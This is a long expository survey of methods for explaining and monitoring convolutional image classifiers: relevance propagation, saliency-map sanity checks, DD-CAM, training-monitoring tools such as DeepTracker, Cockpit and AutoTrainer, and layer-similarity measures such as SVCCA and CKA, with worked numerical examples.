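Layer-wise relevance propagation aims to find how much of the score each pixel accounts for. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score and pass it back through the network as "relevance". Their conservation rule requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the same total:

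s = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = sum over all pixels

In the simplest version, each unit j divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i has the value xᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ, it contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the unit's sum zⱼ, and it receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Consider a network with two pixels, two hidden units and no biases:

```
x₁ = 1,  x₂ = 2

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 4
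h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ - x₂) = 1
s  = h₁ + 2h₂       = 6

                   to x₁    to x₂
from h₁ (R = 4)      2        2
from h₂ (R = 2)      6       -4
total                8       -2
```

h₁ and h₂ contributed 4 and 2 to the score of 6, so they receive those amounts as relevance. The two pixels contributed equally to h₁, so each receives half of its relevance, or 2. They contributed 3 and −2 to h₂, which sum to 1, so the first pixel receives 3 times h₂'s relevance, or 6, and the second receives −2 times that relevance, or −4. The pixels' totals are 8 and −2, which again add up to 6.

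In a ReLU network without biases, this version gives the same result as gradient × input. Near this image, s = 8x₁ − x₂, so the gradients are 8 and −1, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives 8 and −2. Biases absorb some of the relevance, so in most real networks the two results match only approximately.

The relevances can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The first adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator, which limits the ratios but loses relevance. With ε = 1, h₂ would pass on 3 and −2 and lose half its relevance. The second handles positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, h₂ would pass on 4 and −2, and the total would remain 2.

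Conservation alone doesn't make a map faithful. Giving each pixel a relevance of 3 would also satisfy it, but would hide that the second pixel lowered the score. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar counterexample. They define the method as a set of constraints, so different algorithms that satisfy them can produce different maps of the same image.

### What a heat map leaves out

All of these maps show where in the image the influence came from, but not which property of that region mattered. If a map for network B highlighted the water around a ferry, the network might be responding to the water's colour, its ripples or the straight line of the horizon. Bach and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they applied their method to an older type of classifier that was not a neural network. The maps for "cat" highlighted fur, but also wood and plaster with a similar texture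 and colour, so they could not show which of these properties the classifier used.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the same problem with Grad-CAM, which can easily locate a cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat. Guided Grad-CAM highlights the stripes, but this doesn't prove that they caused the network's choice. In another example, a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses was influenced by faces and hairstyles. The map could not show that gender was the relevant property, so the researchers inferred this from the network's mistakes with female doctors and male nurses, and from the mix of people in the training images.

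A heat map can also look right when the answer is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues made very small changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the correct animals. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, but someone who saw only those two maps could not tell that the network had been fooled.

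One can test which property matters by changing only one, for instance by turning the water brown but keeping the ripples. Comparing many maps can also help, and some researchers cluster them to find recurring cues.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) warned that people can mistake such outlines for an explanation. It proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned.

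"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, starting with the final layer and continuing until no learned weights were left. It also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random.

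The verdict on Grad-CAM depends partly on how one measures similarity, though. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

After several blocks of the network were randomised, a bird was still recognisable in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input. The signs of the values were scrambled, however, so the rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed ones. Both methods multiply by the image, so the bird's outline appears whatever the gradients are. The same applies to the simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which often amounts to gradient × input.

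A second test trained networks on the same images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still highlighted most of each digit and could easily have passed for sensible explanations.

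Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outlines to convolution itself. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant across a plain surface and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter's weights are random.

These results cast doubt on an earlier experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, who showed 54 people maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. People rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so people could apparently tell the better network from its maps. But the networks also differ in architecture, which affects the maps even when the weights are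 random, so the ratings may have had little to do with what either network had learned.

### Is the randomisation test fair?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the failures come from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it. A random network may also respond to the digit for the same reason, and then the two maps will be similar even if the method works perfectly.

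They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it. In one task, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle, a circle or no extra shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, was present, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network, and both maps differed from a random network's. In another task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps of a random network and of one not trained for the task highlighted both photographs.

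Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But the tasks showing this were purpose-built and judged mainly by looking at examples, and they do not overturn the finding that its maps of ordinary photographs barely change. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

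In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with a form of occlusion. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. On the randomisation test, guided backpropagation had scored worse than all three.

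They give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that noisy maps score well on the test. SSIM includes a term for how two maps vary together, which is close to zero if both are random speckle. A method that drew fresh noise every time would get an excellent score without explaining anything. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

Their second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still produce learned features, and strong activations tend to contribute most to the next layer whatever its weights are. For example, if one activation is ten times as strong as another and both receive random weights from the same bell curve, the weaker one has only about a 6% chance of making the larger contribution. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections that carry activations past a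 layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet, the class scores still resembled the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Several of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise follows from the formula for SSIM and doesn't depend on their method. They also cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs of the values.

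Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

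Their other version avoids comparing maps with each other. It measures how disordered a map's values are, using their entropy ξ, before and after randomising the whole network:

change = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

A faithful map should become more disordered, giving a positive number. The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of transformer and cites the low similarity after randomisation as evidence for its maps. Other researchers test heat maps by planting a known fault in a network and checking whether the maps reveal it.

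### Finding a minimal set of units

Grad-CAM adds up all the feature maps in a layer, including many that the network could do without. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of units that is enough to produce the same label when all the other units in the layer are set to zero. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any one of its units would change the label. Setting a unit to zero avoids having to choose between a grey square and a blurred patch, because a unit already outputs zero when it detects nothing.

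The search comes from delta debugging, a technique for finding which part of an input crashes a program. Khadka and colleagues illustrate it with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are needed. The search first removes units 1 to 4, which changes the label, so it restores them. Removing units 5 to 8 doesn't change the label, so it discards them. It then splits the remaining four units into pairs, but removing either pair changes the label. Finally, it tests single units, discards 1 and 3, and stops because removing either 2 or 4 would change the label. The heat map is the sum of the remaining feature maps, each weighted by how far the class score falls without it.

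The set is not necessarily the smallest possible, and a different order of removal might produce a different set. For networks where each unit adds independently to the class scores, Khadka and colleagues use a faster search that tests every unit once. They say that its result is also minimal, which seems too strong. Suppose that three units add 2, 4 and −5 to the correct class's lead over its only rival, giving a lead of 1. The search keeps the first two, because removing either would lose the lead, and then discards the third. The lead is now 6, so the first unit is no longer needed, but the search doesn't test it again.

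Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven related methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using six convolutional networks and two transformers. DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons. One measure was how much confidence a network lost when given only the highlighted parts of an image. The average loss was 13.9% with DD-CAM and 15.3% with Grad-CAM for three convolutional networks with simple final layers, and 16.1% and 19.1% for three VGG networks. These improvements are modest, and DD-CAM takes much longer to run.

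The difference was larger on 1,000 chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. The intersection over union between the highlighted region and the box averaged 0.263 for DD-CAM, 0.181 for the next best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. DD-CAM covered 69% of the boxed area on average, but only 31% of what it highlighted lay inside the box. These scores are an uncertain guide to faithfulness, because a box marks the disease, which may not be what the network used. If a network relied on a label printed in the corner of the X-ray, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the label and score zero.

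## What do weights, gradients and per-class results reveal during training?

Training a large network can take days or weeks, so developers want to find out early if a run is going wrong. Most watch a few summary figures, such as training loss, validation error and gradient size. These figures can show that something is wrong but often not why. Because they are averages, they can also hide a filter that has stopped learning or a class that the network never recognises. Researchers have therefore built tools that track individual layers, filters and classes, and others that detect common faults automatically.

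### What the usual figures can show

For *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) worked with three experts on convolutional networks for about nine months and wrote down their rules of thumb. Loss and error should both fall over time, and a training loss that keeps rising or swings violently is a warning. A large gap between training and validation error suggests that the network is overfitting, or memorising its training images. If there is no gap at all, the network may be too limited for the task. But loss and error curves don't show which layer or filter is at fault, and they can't reveal a shortcut that also works on the validation images.

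Two runs can even have the same loss curve for opposite reasons, as Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) show in *Cockpit*. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², so the gradient is 2w. Starting from w = 1, we can train it with a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.9:

```
                      start   step 1   step 2   step 3

w at rate 0.1          1       0.8      0.64     0.51
w at rate 0.9          1      -0.8      0.64    -0.51
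loss at either rate    1       0.64     0.41     0.26
```

At the low learning rate, the weight moves slowly down one side of the loss valley, while at the high rate it jumps from one side to the other. The two runs have the same loss at every step, even though the first needs a higher learning rate and the second a lower one.

Cockpit, a monitoring tool that Schneider and colleagues built, distinguishes these cases by estimating where each step lands. It fits a parabola to the loss along the direction of the step and reports a number α, which is −1 at the starting point, 0 at the bottom of the valley and 1 at the same height on the other side. In the example, α is −0.8 at the low rate and 0.8 at the high rate. On the problems they tested, all the good runs had a median α above zero, so some overshooting seems to help. But developers can't aim for one value of α, because the best value differed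 between problems and extreme overshooting gave poor results.

A check on the learning rate that takes less computation is to divide the size of each update by the size of the weights. If a layer's weights, treated as one long vector, have a length of 10 and an update has a length of 0.01, the ratio is 0.001. The experts who worked on DeepTracker considered this about right. A much lower ratio suggests the learning rate is too low, and a much higher one suggests it is too high. But a layer can have a normal ratio even if a few of its filters never change.

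Gradients can also become too small or too large as backpropagation carries them towards the input, because it multiplies them by a slope at every layer. The sigmoid, an older alternative to ReLU, has a slope of at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers contribute a factor of at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. Unless large weights compensate, the early layers barely learn. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. When gradients grow out of control instead, it is called the exploding gradient problem.

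Developers can miss vanishing gradients if they look only at the network as a whole. Schneider and colleagues compared two small convolutional networks that differed only in using ReLU or the sigmoid. The sigmoid network trained considerably worse, but its overall gradient distribution looked similar to the ReLU network's. This was because most of the weights were in the fully connected layers near the output. Histograms for each layer showed that many gradients in several layers were practically zero.

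In another example, someone forgets to rescale the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1. Many image viewers rescale pictures automatically, so the training images look normal. But the gradients have the wrong scale, so standard learning rates may no longer work. A histogram of the gradients makes the wrong scale obvious, while the loss curve shows only that training is slow.

A run can also look stuck when it isn't. While training one network, Schneider and colleagues saw the loss and the gradient size stay almost constant for about the first 100 steps, as if the starting weights were bad. But the curvature of the loss was falling steadily, and the network then began to learn. Someone watching only the loss might have stopped the run.

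Cockpit's developers chose all of these examples themselves, and they acknowledge that a larger user study could provide more evidence. The extra training time is manageable. On a small test network, training took less than twice as long with the fastest set of measurements running at every step, and running the full set once per epoch added almost no time.

### Filters that stop learning

A filter followed by ReLU can stop learning permanently. Let z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b be its weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ at one position, including the bias b, and a = ReLU(z) its output. The gradient for each weight is a sum, over all positions and images in the batch, of terms of the form

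∂L/∂wᵢ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z × xᵢ

The middle factor is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. If z is negative at every position in every training image, all the terms are zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights and the bias unchanged. The filter is then dead, meaning that it outputs zero for every image and can't recover.

The edge filter from the first example has three weights of 1, three of 0 and three of −1. With pixels between 0 and 1, its weighted sum cannot exceed 3. If one oversized update pushed its bias to −4, z would be at most −1 for any image, and the filter would be dead. A filter in a deeper layer might recover if changes in earlier layers altered its inputs, but a first-layer filter always receives the same training images, so it cannot recover this way.

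Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers of weights, on ImageNet and found two filters that appeared to be dead. Recording every update would have taken several petabytes, so they planned to save the weights, gradients and classification results about seven times per epoch, which reduced the log to about one terabyte. Their tool, DeepTracker, displays each filter as a thin horizontal strip whose colour shows how much the weights changed between recordings. Two of the 64 filters in the first layer had strips of constant colour because their weights never changed during the run.

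The experts were surprised, and to test whether the two filters mattered, they set the weights of both to zero. The network's overall performance stayed the same. When they did this to randomly chosen filters in the same layer instead, the network misclassified a few thousand more of the 50,000 validation images. The experts could not have found the two filters from the error curve, because the network performed equally well without them.

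The experts suspected that the initial learning rate had been too high. The run used 32 graphics cards with 32 images each, so every batch had 1,024 images. They had followed a common rule of multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. They concluded that the rule may fail for very large batches and that the remedy is a warm-up, starting with a lower learning rate and raising it later.

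This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't record activations, so they couldn't check directly that the two filters always output zero. They also don't report a second run with a warm-up to see whether the dead filters disappeared. The experiment with zeroed weights is the best evidence, because later layers would probably have used the filters if their output had carried any information. The experts removed both from the design to make the network faster and save memory, though removing two filters from one layer must have saved little.

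In one middle layer, a few filters kept changing strongly late in training, when the rest had almost stopped changing. Setting these filters to zero also had no effect on overall performance. The experts were not surprised, because a ResNet's skip connections let it work even without some entire layers, but they could not fully explain why the filters kept changing.

### What happens to individual classes

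DeepTracker also records which validation images the network classifies correctly at each check. Liu and colleagues grouped the 1,000 classes by how their error rates changed over time. The network learned some classes almost immediately and still failed on others at the end of training, so most of the later improvement came from classes of medium difficulty. The experts suggested that training might go faster if developers removed the easy classes early on, but they did not test this.

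The error rates of many classes changed suddenly, although the experts had expected them to fall steadily. To find these changes, the program looks for images whose result has stayed the same for several checks and then flips between right and wrong. It counts these flips for each class, and also counts images that flip and then stay the same. Three sudden peaks in the overall error curve coincided with many such flips. The flips were most common in the first stage of training, when the learning rate was highest. The experts took this as another sign that the rate was slightly too high.

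In the mushroom class, nearly all the images flipped between two consecutive checks, and the network classified them more reliably afterwards. The experts thought the network had jumped to a better solution for this class, possibly because the learning rate had just been reduced. A few mushrooms remained misclassified throughout the run. The experts saw that these were white or orange, whereas the correctly classified ones were red, and concluded that the network relied heavily on colour to recognise mushrooms. This is a reasonable guess, but each class has only 50 validation images, and nobody recoloured the mushrooms in the images to test whether the network changed its classification.

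Liu and colleagues also looked for the filters that changed most when a class flipped. One group in the first layer was associated with many classes whose photographs contained large areas of blue sky or sea. Two filters elsewhere changed sharply while the network was doing unusually well on gongs, and the experts suspected that these filters were important for recognising them. But when they set the filters to zero, the results for gongs did not change, so a filter and a class's results can change at the same time without the results depending on that filter.

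Liu and colleagues admit that there is still a gap between finding such patterns and making training faster. DeepTracker also analysed a stored log after the run had finished, so it could not help anyone stop a bad run early. The evidence for its usefulness comes from case studies with the three experts who had helped design it. About 20 other specialists at a workshop and a separate group of 12 liked the system, but nobody compared developers who used it with developers who did not.

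More recent work tracks which classes a network confuses. For *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Every five epochs, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of several layers to reproduce the network's own predictions. They used these classifiers to count how often images of one class were classified as another, and drew the classes as a graph in which thicker arrows mark more frequent confusions.

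After one epoch, when the network was 3% accurate, it assigned many images to a few classes, including computer keyboards, the sea and possums. Changing the order of the training images changed which classes these were, even with the same starting weights. By epoch 26, at 55% accuracy, the classes it confused with each other had begun to form groups such as trees, animals and people. By the end of training, at 70% accuracy, it confused classes from different groups less often.

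The finished network often confused maples with oaks. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that many of the maples had red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks were green, so they changed the leaf colours in five photographs of each. The network then correctly classified one maple it had previously called an oak, and the probability of "oak" fell consistently for the recoloured oaks. Ten images is a small sample, but this is better evidence than the mushroom example because the researchers changed the suspected cue. However, they found the confusion in the finished network, so an ordinary table of its errors would have shown it without any monitoring during training.

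The network also confused boys, girls and babies. When 31 people labelled the same images, they made similar mistakes, though fewer. Some errors therefore persist because the labels are ambiguous, and adjusting the learning rate won't remove them. Someone still has to interpret the method's graphs, and training the extra classifiers takes computing time.

A record of past answers can also help repair a network. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuRecover, a method that looks for a point in training when the network correctly classified an image it now gets wrong. It compares the weights from that point with the current ones to find which to adjust.

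### Watching a run while it happens

*DeepEyes* and *In situ TensorView*, both from 2018, display a network's internal activity during training. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues built *DeepEyes* to help designers choose the number of layers and filters without retraining the network for every change. The tool first identifies layers that have settled, so users don't waste time on filters that are still changing rapidly.

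It does this by measuring how selectively a layer responds to small patches of the input. For each patch, it divides the activation of every filter by their total, giving fractions pᵢ that add up to 1, and calculates the perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ)

With four filters, the perplexity of their responses to a patch is 1 if only one filter responds and 4 if all respond equally. A histogram shows the values for many patches, and a layer counts as stable when its histogram stops shifting. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer was stable after 300 training steps.

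DeepEyes also shows each filter's strongest activation and how often the filter responds. After 100 steps, 10 of the 20 filters in the digit network's first layer had very low activations, and several others responded to every input. Pezzotti and colleagues concluded that the layer was larger than necessary. DeepEyes measures filter responses directly, whereas DeepTracker was used to find weights that didn't change. But a filter that responds weakly after 100 steps could still become active later in training.

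*In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) uses software from scientific simulation to draw a network's weights and activations as it trains. One view plots three of the weights as a path through space. In a small network trained to recognize digits, the path wandered at a learning rate of 0.001 but was almost straight at 0.05, where the network stopped learning. The plot makes the failure easy to see, but the loss curve would presumably have flattened too.

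Their tool also looks for duplicate filters. If two filters always give the same activation a, and a filter in the next layer multiplies their activations by v₁ and v₂, their contribution is v₁a + v₂a = (v₁ + v₂)a. We can then delete one filter and change the other's weight to v₁ + v₂. Chen and colleagues reduced the first layer from 16 filters to 12 in this way within five epochs, and report an accuracy of 99.17% after 40 epochs. They don't say how accurate the network would have been with all 16.

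They chose which filters to merge by correlation, which is not quite the right test because it ignores scale. If the second of two filters always responds exactly twice as strongly as the first, their correlation is 1, but the combined weight should be v₁ + 2v₂, not v₁ + v₂. Further training may correct such errors, but a designer who merges filters in a finished network should also check their scale.

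Liu, Shi and colleagues (2017) present DGMTracker in *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models*. It is meant for networks that generate data, which are harder to train than ordinary image classifiers. The DeepTracker team considered it the closest earlier work to their own but thought it would struggle with a network and dataset as large as theirs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a newer tool of this kind in *An In-Situ Visual Analytics Framework for Deep Neural Networks* at a visualisation conference that November, citing the difficulty of training networks with so many weights.

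### Detecting faults automatically

Few people can watch graphs for days. The same program may also fail on one run and succeed on the next. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *AUTOTRAINER*, trained a 34-layer network on handwritten digits 100 times with the same settings. In 80 runs, so many units died that the average accuracy was only 11%, about the same as guessing. The other 20 runs averaged 85%. The runs differed only in chance factors such as the random starting weights.

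AutoTrainer is a program that monitors a training run for five faults: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dead units, an oscillating loss and slow learning. It has a rule for detecting each one. For example, it reports dead units if the share of units with zero gradient stays above a threshold for several checks while training accuracy is still low. When it detects a fault, it tries standard remedies one at a time. For dead units, these include replacing ReLU with a variant that lets some gradient through for negative inputs, and adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer so that fewer units are negative for every input.

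Zhang and colleagues tested AutoTrainer on 495 networks, of which 262 had at least one of the five faults. AutoTrainer detected all 316 faults, raised no false alarms on the other networks, and repaired 309. The average accuracy of the repaired networks rose from 32% to 80%. Monitoring a healthy run added about 1% to the training time, while runs that needed repair took about twice as long. *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* describes an extended version that handles eight faults and repaired 98% of those it detected in a set of 701 networks.

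These results are impressive, but most of the networks were small, and many came from online reports of programs that had clearly failed. The only image collections in the original test were handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures. AutoTrainer is designed to rescue failing runs, not to find waste in successful ones. Its rule for dead units would miss the two filters that DeepTracker found, because they were a tiny share of a network that was otherwise learning well.

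Other researchers have tried to go beyond AutoTrainer's rules. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) covers eight symptoms and aims to locate the cause and recommend a fix, whereas AutoTrainer tries remedies until one works. *DeepFD* (2022) criticises AutoTrainer for depending on rules people define in advance. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), a later system called Deep4Deep uses a second neural network to recognise fault patterns in both the program's code and its behaviour during training. Its developers found that it detected and located faults more accurately than AutoTrainer and DeepDiagnosis, and in less time.

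## How do the learned concepts change during training, and can they give early warning?

Weights, gradients and error tables can show that a filter is changing, but not what it is learning to detect. To see this, Zeiler and Fergus picked units at random from each layer of a network and, at eight points between epochs 1 and 64 of training, projected each unit's strongest activation back to the pixels. In the lower layers, the projected images settled within a few epochs. In the upper layers, features developed only after 40 to 50 epochs, which the researchers took as a reason to train networks until they fully converge.

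They judged this by eye, and each picture showed only the strongest activation across all the training images, so it jumped whenever a different image produced the strongest one. A jump could mean that the unit had learned something new, or only that two images with nearly equal activations had swapped ranks. Later researchers therefore measured the change across many images, and some of them argue that developers can use such measurements to tell when a run is going wrong.

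### Why checkpoints are hard to compare

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment of training. Comparing the same unit across checkpoints, such as unit 57 at epochs 10 and 20, can be misleading because training can spread a pattern over several units or move it to another one. The later layers can adjust to these changes so that the network's answers stay the same. Units in separately trained networks can't be matched by number, because there is no natural correspondence between them (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2020).

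One solution is to compare whole layers. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, ran the same images through two versions of a layer and recorded each unit's outputs as a long list of numbers. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, first replaces the units with mixtures of units and keeps just enough of these to account for 99% of the variation. It then finds the mixture in one layer and the mixture in the other that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair, and so on. The similarity is the average of these correlations:

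similarity = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k

where k is the number of mixtures kept for the smaller layer.

Raghu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and compared the layers throughout training with their final state. Layers near the input reached their final form first, though the very top layers did not fit this pattern. This broadly supports what Zeiler and Fergus had seen. It also suggested saving computation by stopping updates to the layers one after another, starting from the bottom. In both networks, this reduced the computation needed for training and improved accuracy on new images.

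Researchers disagree about why the lower layers settle first. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes this to flatter minima, meaning that the loss changes more gently around these layers' best weights, so their gradients are steadier. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that some proposed explanations contradict each other. The lower layers may stop changing because they have found good weights, or because the gradients that reach them have become too small. Gradients that are too small would be a fault, but a similarity curve would look much the same in both cases.

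Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) found in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that measures based on canonical correlation ignore how strong each direction in activation space is, so a weak direction counts as much as a dominant one. They also proved that any measure unaffected by all stretching and mixing of these directions cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many units as there are test images, because it gives them all the same score. Convolutional layers can easily be this wide if each position in a feature map counts separately. SVCCA avoids part of the problem by discarding weak directions.

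Their alternative, centred kernel alignment or CKA, ignores the order of the units, rotations and overall scale, but not uneven stretching. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical layers and 0 for unrelated ones.

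A single number for a whole layer can't show which concepts have changed. Suppose that a layer has one unit for fur and one for wheels, and that we test it on four images. At a later checkpoint, one of the units has stopped responding:

```
                    early           wheels lost     fur lost
                    fur  wheels     fur  wheels     fur  wheels

toy dog on wheels    1     1         1     0         0     1
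dog                  1    -1         1     0         0    -1
car                 -1     1        -1     0         0     1
empty beach         -1    -1        -1     0         0    -1

CKA with early                         0.71            0.71
```

In both cases CKA is 16 / (√32 × 4) = 0.71, so it shows that the network has lost a concept, but not whether that concept is fur or wheels. SVCCA would be 1 both times and so would not show the loss, because it averages over only the one remaining direction, which matches perfectly.

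CKA can also change when nothing important has changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that started with two identical copies of a layer's activations and moved the activations for a single image in one copy. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. This can happen because the formula squares its terms, which lets one distant image outweigh all the others. CKA values also have no intuitive meaning, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), so a developer who saw a score of 0.8 could not tell whether it indicated a problem.

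The measures are still useful for finding when a layer changes. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for 4,000 epochs, continuing long after both had memorised their training images. The transformer's layers changed together at about the time it began to memorise unusual images, and again at about the time it had fitted them all. Only some of the ResNet's layers changed at these times.

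Sharon and Dar also found that a layer that settles early can change again later. When they trained convolutional networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, the first layer ended up more like its random starting state than like its state at the best epochs before memorisation was complete. CKA could not show which features the layer had lost.

Researchers can also track a specific concept that they choose in advance. A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that separates images of a concept, such as stripes, from other images. The more accurately it separates them, the more clearly the layer represents the concept. *FastCAV* (2025) tracked these directions while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their average accuracy rose during training and jumped each time the learning rate dropped tenfold, though accuracy for individual concepts changed less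 regularly. The method can't reveal concepts that nobody chose to test, and the network may not use every concept that a layer represents.

### One map for all checkpoints

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConceptEvo, a tool that works without a list of concepts. It places units from different layers, checkpoints and networks in a shared space, where units that respond to the same images lie close together.

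ConceptEvo starts with a fully trained reference network and finds the ten images that activate each unit most strongly. It then samples pairs of units that have an image in common, so that units with more images in common form pairs more often. Each unit n gets a position vₙ, a list of 30 numbers that are random at first. For each pair n and m, gradient descent adjusts the positions to increase

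log σ(vₙ · vₘ) + Σᵣ log(1 − σ(vₙ · vᵣ)) + Σᵣ log(1 − σ(vₘ · vᵣ))

where σ is the sigmoid function and r runs over three randomly chosen units. The first term pulls the pair together, and the other two push both units away from the random ones.

To add other checkpoints and networks, the program also gives each image a position. It chooses these positions so that the average for a unit's ten images is as close as possible to the unit's own position. It then places each unit from another network at the average position of that unit's top images. Suppose three photographs of cars lie at (4, 2), (4, −3) and (4, 1), where the first number reflects wheels and the second reflects the background. Their average is (4, 0), which keeps the wheels they share and cancels out the backgrounds.

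Park and colleagues tested the map on 260 paid participants. Each task showed six units, with nine image patches for each. Five of the units lay close together on the map, and the sixth was an intruder chosen at random. Participants, who didn't know there might be an intruder, selected all the units that seemed to show the same thing. The researchers scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.90 for groups from the reference network and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and epochs.

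The map therefore groups units that people also consider similar, even if they come from different networks. But a random intruder is fairly easy to spot, and the patches show only what activates each unit most, which is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Participants agreed less well when they described the groups in their own words. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two descriptions of the same group scored 0.38 to 0.40 on average, compared with 0.28 for descriptions chosen regardless of group and 0.455 for descriptions of groups that the researchers had picked by hand.

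Park and colleagues also checked whether the changes they saw affected the network's answers. They defined the importance of a unit's change between two epochs for a class as the share of that class's images whose class score the change raises. In VGG16, one unit that had responded to orange circles came to respond to hands, and this change had an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie". This surprised the researchers until they found that over 70% of the bow ties in the training images were on a person.

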